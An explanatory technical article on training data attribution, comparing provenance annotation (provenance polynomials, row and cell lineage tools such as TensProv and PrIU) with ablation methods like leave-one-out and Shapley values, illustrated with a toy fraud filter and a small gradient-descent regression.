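# Tracing how training data influences model predictions by annotating data flow and removing data

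## What tracing a prediction back to training data means

Training data attribution studies which training data shaped a particular output of a machine learning model, and by how much. A bank might use it to find out why its fraud filter let a payment through, and a laboratory might use it to find which mislabelled images made its classifier less accurate. Two common methods are annotation and ablation. Annotation attaches a tag to every data value (a table cell, a row, a document or a whole source) and carries the tags through each step of the computation, so that the output comes with a list of the data values that went into it. Ablation removes some data values, retrains the model and compares the outputs.

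Both methods trace how training data shaped a model's behaviour, which *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls contributive attribution. The paper distinguishes this from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, as a footnote supports a sentence. The two can give different results. In fact-tracing work that the paper cites, training examples influenced a model towards its answer without stating the fact in question.

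### One computation from data to prediction

Training is a computation that turns data into parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Prediction combines those parameters with a new input. A single data-flow graph can represent both computations. Each node is an operation, and an edge runs from each operation to any other that uses its result.

A very small fraud filter might be trained on three past payments. Row A is an ordinary payment of 100 dollars, row B is an ordinary payment of 300 dollars, and row C is a fraudulent payment of 900 dollars. The training procedure groups the rows by label, finds the largest ordinary amount and the smallest fraudulent one, and sets a threshold halfway between them, at 600 dollars. The filter scores a new payment by subtracting the threshold from its amount, and flags the payment if the score is above zero. A payment of 550 dollars scores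 −50, so it passes.

In the graph, A and B feed a "largest" node, C feeds a "smallest" node, and both feed a node that takes the midpoint. Training ends with its result, 600, which is the model's only parameter. The 600 and the new payment then feed a subtraction, and comparing the result with zero gives the prediction. A neural network's graph has the same general form but is far longer, because training takes many small steps, each of which computes an adjustment from a batch of examples and the previous step's parameters.

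We can annotate this computation by giving each row its own label and attaching to every result the labels of all its inputs. The 300 from the "largest" node carries the labels A and B, the 900 carries C, and the threshold and the score of −50 both carry A, B and C. The lineage of the prediction is its list of labels together with the operations the rows passed through. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009), a survey of tracing methods for database queries, calls systems "eager" if they build the lineage while the computation runs and "lazy" if they work it out later from the source data, the output and the query. Lazy systems add no overhead until someone requests the lineage, but they fail if the source data has gone by then.

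Ablation starts from the same three rows. Remove one, run the same training procedure on the rest, and the result is a counterfactual model, the one that would have existed had the row never been there. The simplest measurement is the leave-one-out effect:

effect of a row = (output of the model trained without the row) − (output of the model trained on everything)

| Row removed | Threshold | Score for a payment of 550 | Leave-one-out effect on the score |
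|---|---|---|---|
| none | 600 | −50 | |
| A | 600 | −50 | 0 |
| B | 500 | +50 | 100 |
| C | none | none | undefined |

The filter would have flagged the payment if B had been removed from the training data. Removing C leaves no fraudulent row, so the procedure cannot set a threshold. Anyone running the ablation therefore has to decide beforehand what to count as the output of a failed training run.

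The sign of a row's effect depends on which output is measured and on the order of subtraction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the model's loss on a test example (a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse) and subtract the loss with the row from the loss without it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, use a performance score and subtract the score without the row from the score with it. Under both conventions, a positive number means that the row helped. Real training also involves chance, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. The fraud filter always arrives at the same threshold, but a neural network trained twice on the same data may give two different predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore treat the effect, strictly speaking, as an average over repeated runs.

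### Taking part and making a difference

Row A is in the prediction's lineage because the training procedure compared 100 with 300 to find the largest ordinary amount, but its leave-one-out effect is zero. In the following sections, the output depends on a value when a path in the data-flow graph leads from the value to the output. The value has an effect when the output would differ without it. A path does not guarantee an effect, as row A shows, but an effect requires a path because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd write, training instances "can only influence a model if they are used during training".

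The gap is clearer when a row is duplicated. If a fourth row, B′, repeats B exactly, the threshold stays at 600. When either copy is removed, the other still supplies the 300, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, though B had an effect of 100 before it was duplicated. Removing both copies has a joint effect of 100, which lowers the threshold to 500, so the filter flags the payment.

The same thing happens in less contrived models. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that labels a new point by a vote among its five nearest training points. For the chosen test points, only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values, and copying every training point once made those zero too. Other scores average a point's contribution over many subsets of the data; the best known are Shapley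 values, which a later section explains. Most of the non-zero scores of this kind stayed non-zero after the copying.

Whether a second copy is redundant depends on the operations it passes through. If the filter had used the average ordinary amount instead of the largest, B′ would have raised that average, and removing B′ would have lowered the threshold from about 567 to 550.

Deleting row A changes nothing, but altering one of its cells can reverse the verdict. If a clerk had marked A as fraudulent by mistake, the smallest fraudulent amount would be 100, the threshold would be 200, and the filter would flag the payment of 550 dollars. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) defines one part of a result as depending on one part of the source data whenever changing the second could change the first. This is stricter than the existence of a path, because a computation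 can read a value that has no effect on the result. It is broader than a leave-one-out effect, because it allows any change and not only deletion. The paper also proves that no algorithm can compute the smallest correct set of annotations in general, so its techniques may list more inputs than the output depends on.

Matlin and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. Removing a document, slightly increasing its weight, and replacing the whole mixture of sources are different interventions with different counterfactuals, and an estimate for one is not evidence about another.

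### Origins in databases and statistics

Annotation comes from database research. A query combines rows from several tables into an answer, and a user who distrusts the answer wants to know which data it came from. Wang and Madnick were the first to explore forwarding information about sources while a query ran, in Polygen, a system they described in 1990. Cui and colleagues formally defined lineage in 2000, and *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished why-provenance from where-provenance.

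Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan explain these notions with a travel website. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers and another lists tours. The results of a query for agencies that offer boat tours include BayTours, which has one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. The lineage of that result is a flat set of rows containing the agency's row and both tour rows. Why-provenance breaks the set into witnesses, groups of rows that each suffice to produce the result. The two witnesses are the agency row with the Santa Cruz tour and the agency row with the Monterey tour. BayTours therefore remains in the results if either tour is deleted, just as the threshold remained at 600 when one copy of B was removed. Where-provenance identifies the cell a value was copied from, which for the phone number is in the agency's row. How-provenance adds how the rows were combined, including whether the same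 row was used twice. Green and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as algebraic expressions called provenance polynomials, which the next section covers.

All three kinds of provenance describe a particular computation, so computing the same answer differently can change them. If the query on boat tours takes the agency's name from the tours table instead of the agencies table, it returns the same rows on any database, but the where-provenance of the name changes. An ablation cannot detect this change because it compares only outputs.

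Database researchers noticed fairly early that lineage alone does not explain an answer. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) queried a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton. They had the gothic director Tim Burton in mind, so the answers "Music" and "Musical" were surprising. The combined lineage of these two answers contained 137 rows. To rank such rows, they used a definition of cause from philosophy and artificial intelligence. A row is a counterfactual cause if deleting it removes the answer. It is an actual cause if deleting it removes the answer after certain other rows have been deleted. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other rows that must be deleted first. For "Musical", the film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton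 each scored 1/3, which showed that the query was ambiguous because several directors share that surname.

The definition handles the duplicate in the fraud filter well. B and B′ each have a responsibility of 1/2 for the verdict on the 550-dollar payment, because one copy must be removed before the other becomes decisive. Row A has a responsibility of zero. The definition is still in use. *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management* (2025) restates it and allows insertions and changes of value as interventions, as well as deletions.

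Ablation has its roots in statistics. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed refitting a regression with one observation deleted and measuring how far the estimated coefficients moved. In least squares, this change can be calculated exactly from the full fit, so testing all *n* observations takes one regression instead of *n* + 1. The calculation combines how badly the observation fits with how strongly its position lets it affect the fitted line.

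How poorly a model fits an observation and how much that observation influences the model are separate properties. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, the worst-fitting year (by the residual divided by its standard error) was 1956, but deleting 1951 changed the coefficients far more. Cook's measure of this change was 0.61 for 1951 and only 0.23 for 1956. Cook also extended the measure to the change in a single predicted value when an observation is removed, which is nearly what tracing a prediction back to training data aims to find. For linear regression, this change can be computed exactly without refitting the model. Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, though influence functions, covered in a later section, approximate one.

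### What people want a trace for

The oldest use of tracing is finding faulty data. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar describe a query that averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction and returns a negative average, which is impossible. Annotations narrow the search to a few cells, including a weight of −700 for one protein. They exclude the proteins' names because no change to a name could alter the average.

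Ablation can serve the same purpose, but its results are less certain. Ghorbani and Zou took three data sets containing mislabelled examples, ranked the examples by their measured value to the model and inspected the least valuable first. Ranking by leave-one-out effect worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but only about as well as random inspection for the other two models. Ranking by Shapley value found the bad labels sooner in all three. One likely reason for leave-one-out's weaker results is that removing a single example rarely matters much when many others remain.

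Explaining an error requires knowing how training rows affected the prediction. If the 550-dollar payment turns out to be fraudulent, a lineage of A, B and C is correct but of little help to the bank, whereas the ablation identifies B. But once B′ is in the data, removing any single ordinary row changes nothing, so the bank would not find the cause by removing these rows one at a time. The lineage still contains both copies, and an analyst who sees them can remove them together.

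For deletion requests, lineage matters more than measured effect. When a person asks a company to erase their records, the company needs to know which files, checkpoints and models it derived from them. This is true even if the records have a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the computation still used them. If the company then retrains without the records, it builds the same counterfactual model that an ablation would build. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that machine unlearning, a family of methods for making a trained model forget chosen examples, could in turn remove much of the retraining that ablations require. *Traceprop* (2026), which presents a way of logging attribution data during training, lists unlearning among the present uses of attribution, along with copyright and privacy analysis.

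Deciding how to pay data contributors is harder. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) mentions sharing revenue with them. Under a leave-one-out rule, two contributors who supplied the duplicate rows B and B′ would each earn nothing, even though the filter would have given a different result if both rows were removed. Paying everyone in the lineage would reward A as much as B. Ghorbani and Zou reject the leave-one-out rule for setting payments because it doesn't meet their conditions for an equitable valuation.

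Using the methods together can also reduce the number of training runs. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every row in a data set of *n* rows takes *n* + 1 runs, or more if training involves randomness, but a row with no path to the output doesn't need a run.

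## Recording where each training value came from

The fraud filter's three rows were ready for training. A real bank would build rows like these by filtering, joining and cleaning several raw files, such as a customer list, a purchase log and a list of confirmed frauds. To trace a prediction back to those files, the bank needs a record of every step.

The record starts with an identifier for each raw row, which should include the file, its version and the row number. The row number alone may refer to a different customer in next month's export. Each processing step then links its output rows to the input rows they came from. Tools such as MLflow2PROV, which a later section covers, log the files and settings behind a run but do not link individual rows.

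### Provenance polynomials

A row's name can serve as a symbol in an algebraic expression. Database researchers call this symbol a provenance token. Suppose the bank joins customer row *r* to purchase row *s* to make one training row. The training row is annotated *r*·*s*, where multiplication means that it needs both inputs. If the customer asks the bank to delete her data, the bank sets *r* to 0. The annotation *r*·*s* then equals 0, which means the training row is no longer in the table.

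Addition stands for alternative ways to produce the same row. In a table with one row for each customer who has bought something, this customer's row is annotated with *r*·*s* + *r*·*t* if she made purchases *s* and *t*. Setting *s* to 0 leaves *r*·*t*, so the row stays, but setting *r* to 0 makes the whole sum 0 and removes the row.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give a rule for computing annotations in each basic operation. A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it combines. A union adds the annotations of identical rows. A projection drops columns and adds the annotations of rows that become identical. A filter multiplies the annotations of the rows it keeps by 1 and those of the rows it drops by 0. The resulting polynomials follow the laws of school algebra, but without subtraction.

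Powers record repeated use of a row, and coefficients record repeated derivations. In an example from the same paper, a query combines a three-row table with itself, and one output row is annotated with 2*r*² + *rs*. The query can derive that row in two ways that use *r* twice and one way that uses *r* and *s* once each. Another output row is annotated with 2*s*² + *rs*. Both rows have the same flat lineage, *r* and *s*, but deleting *r* reduces the first polynomial to 0 and the second to 2*s*², so only the second row survives.

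Substituting other values into the polynomial gives other information about the output row. If the table holds five copies of *r* and one of *s*, then 2*r*² + *rs* equals 55, the number of copies of the output row that the query produces. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes a version with security levels, in which multiplication takes the stricter of two levels and addition takes the looser. If *r* is confidential, *s* secret and *t* public, then *r*·*s* + *r*·*t* is confidential, because the row can be derived without *s*. The bank can store the polynomial once and decide later which values to substitute.

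For ablation, the bank can set a removed customer's token to 0 everywhere and get the reduced training table without rerunning the preparation. The result is exact as long as the preparation uses only joins, unions, projections and filters that test one row at a time.

### Totals and filters on totals

A row's polynomial describes when the row exists, but a deletion can also change the numbers in the row. Amsterdamer and colleagues give the example of a department whose three employees earn 20, 10 and 15. Grouping by department gives one row with a total of 45 and the annotation *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃. Setting *p*₃ to 0 to delete the third employee correctly keeps the row, but the total stays at 45 when it should be 30. Listing a total for every set of remaining employees would solve this, but the list can double in length with each extra employee.

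Their solution annotates the number itself:

*p*₁⊗20 + *p*₂⊗10 + *p*₃⊗15

The symbol ⊗ pairs a number with the token of the row that supplied it. Setting *p*₃ to 0 removes the 15 and leaves 30. The same notation works for minimums and maximums. The fraud filter's largest ordinary amount is written A⊗100 max B⊗300, and setting B to 0 gives 100, the same result as the ablation.

When a query filters on a total, the annotation has to include the filter's comparison, because deleting a row can change whether the total passes. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2025) adds up the durations of phone calls for each model of network equipment. One model has calls of 100, 150 and 100, for a total of 350, and both calls of 100 went through the device in row *t*₅. If a filter keeps only models with totals above 150, deleting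 *t*₅ leaves a total of exactly 150, so the model drops out even though one of its calls is still in the data. The annotation therefore keeps the comparison "total > 150" unresolved until someone supplies values for the tokens.

Pintor and colleagues built DataProv, a tool that produces such annotations by rewriting a database query, whichever database runs it. They report that two older tools, Perm and GProM, cannot annotate totals, and that a third, ProvSQL, works only with PostgreSQL and does not support nested queries.

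### What to record for each operation

Data preparation for machine learning includes steps that database queries rarely need, such as filling in missing values or copying rare examples. The record of each step must link its output rows to its input rows, and it usually must include other information too.

| Operation | Link between rows | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | each kept row to its original | the condition and the rows dropped |
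| Join | each output row to a pair of input rows | which input supplied each column |
| Union | each output row to a row in one of the inputs | which input it was; all sources of any merged row |
| Aggregation | each group to all its rows | the function and the numbers it combined |
| Imputation | each row to its earlier version | the method and the whole column before filling |
| Duplication | each copy to its original | any changes made to the copy |

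Aggregation makes later lineage less precise. Chapman, Lauro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance*, call it a "provenance bottleneck" because any value computed from a group's average depends on every row in the group. If the group is the whole table, the value depends on every row in the table.

Imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values, has a similar effect that is harder to notice. If four customers are aged 24, 28, unknown and 44, filling the gap with the mean gives the third customer an age of 32. A record that links each row only to its earlier version does not show that the 32 came from the other three customers. Deleting the fourth customer's data before the preparation runs changes the third customer's age to 26, while deleting the fourth row from the finished table leaves it at 32. These two ablations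 can produce different models, so anyone removing data has to say at which point they remove it.

*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) presents TensProv, a system that keeps a copy of the input to every "contextual" step. A step is contextual if computing one output row takes information from the whole table, as imputation does. For other steps, TensProv can recompute an intermediate row from the linked input rows alone, so it does not store the intermediate tables.

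If the bank made the duplicate row B′ by copying B to give the model more examples like it, the copy should carry B's token. Setting that token to 0 then removes both rows, so the effect of removing one isn't masked by the other still being there. If B′ came from a separate file, it needs its own token, since a request to delete one source would leave the other in place. Copies with a little added noise can still be linked to their originals if the step that makes them records which row each one came from. Synthetic rows generated from many examples at once may have no clear original.

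### Ways to capture the links

Database systems capture lineage either by rewriting the query so that its output includes annotations or by changing the database engine to save the links between inputs and outputs as it runs. Both methods take extra time. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) puts the slowdown from capturing provenance at between 20% and 10,000 times.

Most data preparation for machine learning happens in Python, outside a database. Chapman, Missier and colleagues (2021) wrote a separate provenance function for each type of operation in *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science*. These functions give precise links for the operations they cover, but someone has to write and maintain each one.

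The 2023 system infers what each step did by comparing the table before and after it. Fewer rows suggest a filter, extra columns suggest a new feature, and fewer missing values suggest imputation. Each pattern has a template that specifies which links to create. The system can therefore record steps whose code it cannot inspect, and analysts need to add only a couple of lines to their scripts.

Comparing tables is slow for joins, because the system must work out which pair of input rows produced each output row. A simple search took 0.07 seconds per row, or about 19 hours for a million rows. Chapman and colleagues sped up the search by computing a short code, or hash, from each row's contents and looking up matching codes.

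Inference can also get links wrong. Scaling a column to the range from 0 to 1 uses the column's minimum and maximum, so changing the largest value can change every other result, but the template links each scaled value only to its own original. The template for imputation handles one column at a time, so it misses links to other columns when an imputation method draws on several.

TensProv instead relies on the known behavior of each operation. The pandas library, which most Python users rely on for tables, keeps row labels during a filter, so TensProv only has to compare the labels before and after. A join does not preserve them, so TensProv first adds an identifier column to each input, then reads the identifiers from the result.

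TensProv stores the links between input and output rows as a sparse tensor, an array of zeros and ones, almost all of them zeros. For a join, the array has three dimensions, and the entry at position (*i*, *j*, *k*) is 1 if output row *i* combines row *j* of the left table with row *k* of the right. Storing only the positions of the ones takes three numbers per output row. To trace a raw row forward, TensProv looks up its outputs in the first step's tensor, looks those up in the next, and continues to the end of the pipeline. Reversing the lookups traces a training row back to the raw data.

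Belhajjame and colleagues compared TensProv with the 2023 system on three public data sets about credit, reoffending and income. The last column below gives the sizes that Chapman and colleagues published for their own system.

| Data set | Input rows | TensProv | 2023 system, measured by Belhajjame and colleagues | 2023 system, reported by Chapman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.36 MB | 187 MB | 20 MB |
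| Compas | 7,214 | 3.52 MB | 219 MB | 71 MB |
| Census | 32,561 | 10.44 MB | 4,012 MB | 1.04 GB |

The two sets of figures for the 2023 system differ by a factor of three to nine, perhaps because one set measures memory and the other measures stored records. Even on the more favourable figures, its records are 20 to 100 times larger than TensProv's. TensProv added less than two seconds to each pipeline. Chapman and colleagues reported that their system added 1.8, 1.4 and 28 seconds on their own computer.

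The difference is largest for joins. When Belhajjame and colleagues joined two tables of more than a million rows each, TensProv's record took 6.5 MB and the other system's took 3.04 GB. With tables of about 2.4 and 2.6 million rows, TensProv needed 14.58 MB, and the other system could not complete the join.

### Rows or cells

Much of that gap arises because the 2023 system keeps a record for each cell that a step creates or changes. For the Census data, this produced 3.9 million items and 9.7 million links between them. One step, which turned seven columns of categories into columns of zeros and ones, added 90 columns and therefore 90 new records for each of the 32,561 people.

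Row links are enough for most deletion requests and ablations, since these usually remove whole rows. Cell links are more useful for finding faults. If a training row contains an impossible income, a row link narrows the search to one record, but the analyst still has to find out whether the number came from the salary column, the currency column or a default value.

TensProv gets some of this detail from row links by adding a short note about columns to each step. When a step drops columns from a five-column table, the note 10011 means that it kept the first, fourth and fifth. The same note applies to every row, so TensProv can combine it with the row links to work out which cell an output cell came from, without storing a link for each cell. This is less precise when a step creates several columns at once, because the note lists all the columns that the step read. If one new column came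 from age and another from income, each appears to depend on both age and income.

Arrays of numbers, such as images and sensor readings, often have no meaningful rows, so it is more natural to track individual cells. Zhao and Krishnan (2025), in *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy*, do this in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. They replace each number with one that also carries a list of the original cells it came from. Three 32-bit integers identify each original cell: one for the array and two for the position within it. An operation on a single number copies its list, and an operation on two numbers joins their lists. One of their examples smooths an image and then picks out bright spots, so each spot can be traced to the neighbourhood of pixels that produced it.

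Tracking slows an operation more when more cells feed each result. Operations that treat every cell separately ran up to 5 times slower with tracking, and operations that combine a whole row or column ran up to 44 times slower. On arrays of about 100 million cells, tracking added less than 50 seconds to a combining operation. A simpler version written in Python was up to 275 times slower on the cell-by-cell operations and failed on the largest combining ones. The lists record which cells took part but not how the computation combined them, so, unlike with a polynomial, setting a token to 0 does not give the new result.

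Capturing lineage only where someone will need it also saves time and storage. Zhao and Krishnan describe Hippo, a system for the distributed computing framework Spark, which stores lineage separately from the tables for this reason. For a typical table, it makes sense to link rows at every step and cells only at the few steps where errors are likely or harmful.

### What breaks the record

Custom functions are a problem for every method that relies on recognising operations. If an analyst writes a function that reads a whole table and returns a new one, the tracker can record the input and output but not which cells the function used. The usual fallback is to assume that every output depends on every input. This is safe for a deletion request because it misses nothing, but it is almost useless for finding an error. The scaling template, by contrast, misses some links, so it produces a misleadingly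 helpful short list that may leave out the row that caused the problem.

Updates to software libraries can stop a tracker from working or change what it captures. Between versions 1 and 2 of pandas, some methods lost the option to change a table in place, and trackers that relied on it had to change. Belhajjame and colleagues could not run MLInspect, an earlier tool that intercepts library functions, on Python 3.13.2. Zhao and Krishnan's approach is less exposed to such changes because it attaches tracking to the numbers rather than to each function. With any method, the record should include the library versions, since the same script may produce different links or data a year later.

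Some systems use lazy evaluation, which means they collect a script's steps and rearrange them into a faster plan before running them. Some of the tables that a tracker would compare before and after each step may therefore never exist. The plan also affects the form of the polynomial. In an example from Summers, joining two tables and then adding up the result gives *t*₁·*s*₁ + *t*₁·*s*₂, whereas adding up first gives *t*₁·(*s*₁ + *s*₂). The expressions are equal, but the first contains four tokens and the second three, so a rule that counts tokens would give different answers for the same query. Multiplying out the brackets before comparing records avoids this.

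Fuzzy deduplication, which removes near-duplicate documents, does not fit the algebra. When *x* and *y* are exact duplicates, the surviving document carries *x* + *y* and stays if either source remains. But suppose *x* and *y* differ by a few words and the procedure keeps *x*. Deleting *x* would then add *y* to the training set, because the procedure would no longer remove it. The condition for *y* to appear is "*y* is present and *x* is not", and polynomials cannot express "not". Summers notes that researchers have no agreed form for operations of this kind.

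Near-duplicates also form chains. If *x* resembles *y* and *y* resembles *z*, a procedure may group all three even though *x* and *z* have little in common, and deleting *y* would split the group. A practical solution is to save each group's members, the similarity threshold and the rule for choosing which copy to keep, then rerun deduplication after any removal.

Even when none of these breaks occur, the record ends at the finished training table. It can list the raw rows behind each training row, but it doesn't link training rows to the model's parameters or predictions. Chapman and colleagues set that limit for their system. Adding those links requires carrying the annotations through the training computation, for example as annotated matrices. A later section uses the lists of raw rows to assign Shapley values to raw data.

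## Carrying annotations through the training computation

Training computes parameters by multiplying and adding the numbers in the bank's finished table, often thousands of times. Tracing a parameter back to the table's rows therefore requires a form of provenance polynomial that works for arithmetic on whole tables.

### Annotated matrices

Yan, Tannen and Ives (2016), in *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators*, developed such a form and tried it on matrix inversion and graph analysis. They started from the annotated totals of Amsterdamer and colleagues, which have terms such as *p*⊗20, and replaced the number with a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers). Multiplying two annotated matrices multiplies the annotations and the matrices separately:

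(*p*⊗*A*)(*q*⊗*B*) = (*p*·*q*)⊗(*AB*)

Setting either token to 0 turns the result into a matrix of zeros. Adding annotated matrices keeps terms with different annotations apart.

To use these rules, we split the training table into one piece per row. Suppose three rows have the tokens *p*, *q* and *r*, and their only feature has the values 1, 1 and 2. The column of features becomes

*X* = *p*⊗(1, 0, 0) + *q*⊗(0, 1, 0) + *r*⊗(0, 0, 2)

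Numbers that need no tracing, such as the training settings, carry the annotation 1. Annotations cannot be subtracted from one another, but the matrices may contain negative numbers, so the algebra can represent a training step that lowers a parameter.

### The annotated update rule

In *PrIU*, Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020) applied this algebra to gradient descent, which trains most modern models. Gradient descent starts with initial values for the model's parameters, here called weights, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Each step usually uses a small random batch of rows.

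Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. With squared error, one step on a batch of *B* rows is

*w* ← (1 − ηλ)*w* − (2η/*B*) Σ *xᵢ*(*xᵢ*ᵀ*w* − *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the list of features in row *i*, *yᵢ* is the correct answer, and the expression in the last brackets is the prediction minus the correct answer. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The regularization strength λ pulls the weights towards zero. Multiplying out the brackets and attaching a token *pᵢ* to each row gives the annotated rule:

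*W* ← [(1 − ηλ)*I* − (2η/*N*) Σ *pᵢ*²⊗*xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ] *W* + (2η/*N*) Σ *pᵢ*²⊗*xᵢyᵢ*

*W* stands for the annotated weights, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The matrix *xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ holds the product of every pair of features in the row. The tokens are squared because each term uses the row twice, with *xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ multiplying the features by each other and *xᵢyᵢ* multiplying them by the answer.

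*N* is an annotated count of the batch, *p*₁⊗1 + *p*₂⊗1 + ⋯. Provenance polynomials have no division, so Wu and colleagues write the fraction only as shorthand. Choosing which rows to delete sets every token to 0 or 1, which makes *N* an ordinary whole number.

To delete a row, we set its token to 0 and the tokens of the remaining rows to 1. If deleting a customer makes a training row's annotation in the earlier record 0, the row's token in the update rule also becomes 0. If the deletion changes the row's numbers, as it can after imputation, we have to remove the old row and add the corrected one.

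### Three rows and two steps

For example, the training data could be the rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), where the first number is the feature and the second is the answer. The model has one weight, which starts at 0. The learning rate is 0.1, there is no regularization, and each step uses all three rows. The factor 2η/*N* is therefore 0.2/3, or 1/15. The squares of the features add up to 6, and the products of feature and answer add up to 15.

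Step 1: *w* = 0 − (6 × 0 − 15)/15 = 1.0

Step 2: *w* = 1.0 − (6 × 1.0 − 15)/15 = 1.6

For a new input of 2, the model predicts 3.2. With *N* already set to 3, the annotated weight after the first step is

(1/15)(*p*²⊗1 + *q*²⊗2 + *r*²⊗12)

so the third row supplies 0.8 of the 1.0. The second step multiplies the data by a weight that already contains data, which produces mixed terms such as *p*²*r*².

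Setting *r* to 0 removes every term that contains *r* and reduces *N* from 3 to 2, which raises the factor 2η/*N* to 0.1. The two sums fall to 2 and 3.

Step 1: *w* = 0 − 0.1 × (2 × 0 − 3) = 0.3

Step 2: *w* = 0.3 − 0.1 × (2 × 0.3 − 3) = 0.54

The prediction falls to 1.08, exactly as it would after retraining on the first two rows. This requires the annotation on the count, because dividing by 3 instead of 2 would have given a weight of about 0.37. The same calculation works for the other rows.

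| Row removed | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Prediction at 2 | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| (1, 2) | 1.3 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| (2, 6) | 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.08 | −2.12 |

### Storing sums instead of polynomials

Writing out the annotated weight soon becomes impractical. In this example it has 3 terms after one step, 9 after two and 285 after ten. Wu and colleagues' system, PrIU, never writes it out. In the update rule for linear regression, the data appear only in two sums per batch, Σ*xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ and Σ*xᵢyᵢ*, and neither depends on the weights. PrIU stores both sums for every batch during the original training run. To delete some rows, it computes the same sums for those rows alone, subtracts them from the stored ones, and repeats the training steps from the original starting weights.

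For the three-row regression, the stored sums are 6 and 15, and the count is 3. The third row contributes 4 and 12 to the sums and 1 to the count. Subtracting these leaves sums of 2 and 3 and a count of 2, the same numbers that gave 0.3 and then 0.54.

Storing each row's gradient (its contribution to a step) and subtracting it to delete the row would not work, because the deletion also changes the other rows' gradients. In the original run, the second step started from a weight of 1.0, where the first two rows contribute little. After the third row is deleted, the second step starts from 0.3, where they contribute more. Subtracting the third row's recorded gradients would therefore give 0.4 instead of 0.54.

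PrIU takes as many steps as retraining but saves time by doing less computation in each. Retraining processes every remaining row in a batch, while PrIU processes only the deleted rows and a stored table with one entry for each pair of features. It therefore works best with large batches, few features and small deletions. With 1,000 features, the table for each batch has a million entries, so PrIU compresses it with singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the table's content. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the weights is proportional to the share of the table that the compression discards, and they suggest discarding no more than about 1%.

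The counterfactual model here has the same starting weights and the same batches as the original, minus the deleted rows. Random differences between runs therefore don't affect the comparison, but the result applies only to that training run.

### Why repeated use has to count once

In the three-row regression, the weight approaches 2.5 during gradient descent, but the separate terms of the annotated weight grow without limit. The coefficient of *r*² increases by 0.8 each step, reaching 8 after ten. Terms with higher powers offset this growth (the coefficient of *r*⁴ is −9.6 after ten steps), so the total still converges.

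Wu and colleagues say that an annotated expression converges only if the matrix attached to every annotation converges. They prove that it can fail to converge even when the ordinary weights are guaranteed to. In their counterexample, a term with a high power of one token is multiplied by the number of ways to choose half of the *t* steps. That number grows almost as fast as 2 to the power *t*, which can outpace the shrinking factors in the same term.

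Wu and colleagues solve this by making multiplication idempotent, meaning that *r*·*r* = *r*. Using a row a hundred times then leaves the same annotation as using it once, so *r*², *r*⁴ and other higher powers merge into a single term. In the example, that term's coefficient approaches 3, the weight that the third row would produce alone. They prove that, with this rule, the annotated weights converge on average over the random choice of batches.

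The merger does not affect deletion, because 0 and 1 both equal their own squares. No other number does, so the merged expression can show the effect of including or removing a row, but not the effect of having several copies of it, which database polynomials can show.

### Straight lines for logistic regression

The bank would more likely use logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Its update rule contains the function

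*f*(*z*) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

where *z* is large and positive if the model is confidently right about a row, and large and negative if it is confidently wrong. The value of *f* sets how strongly the row pulls on the weights. Annotated matrices can only pass through addition and multiplication, so they cannot pass through this curve.

PrIU replaces the curve with a straight line *az* + *b* in each of a million equal intervals between −20 and 20, and with a constant outside that range, where the curve is almost flat. The update then has the same form as for linear regression, with *a* multiplying *xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ and *b* multiplying *xᵢyᵢ*. PrIU can therefore again store the sums for each batch and subtract the deleted rows' contributions.

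The lines are extremely accurate, but which line applies to a row depends on the weights. Deleting data changes the weights and may move a row's *z* into another interval, yet PrIU keeps using the line from the original run. For example, if a row originally had *z* = 0, its line is 0.5 − 0.25*z*. If *z* moves to 1, that line gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.27. If *z* moves to 3, it gives −0.25, while the true value is 0.05, so the row would move the weights in the wrong direction.

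Small deletions rarely move *z* that far. Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the expected error in the weights, and the main part of that limit grows with the square of the fraction of rows deleted.

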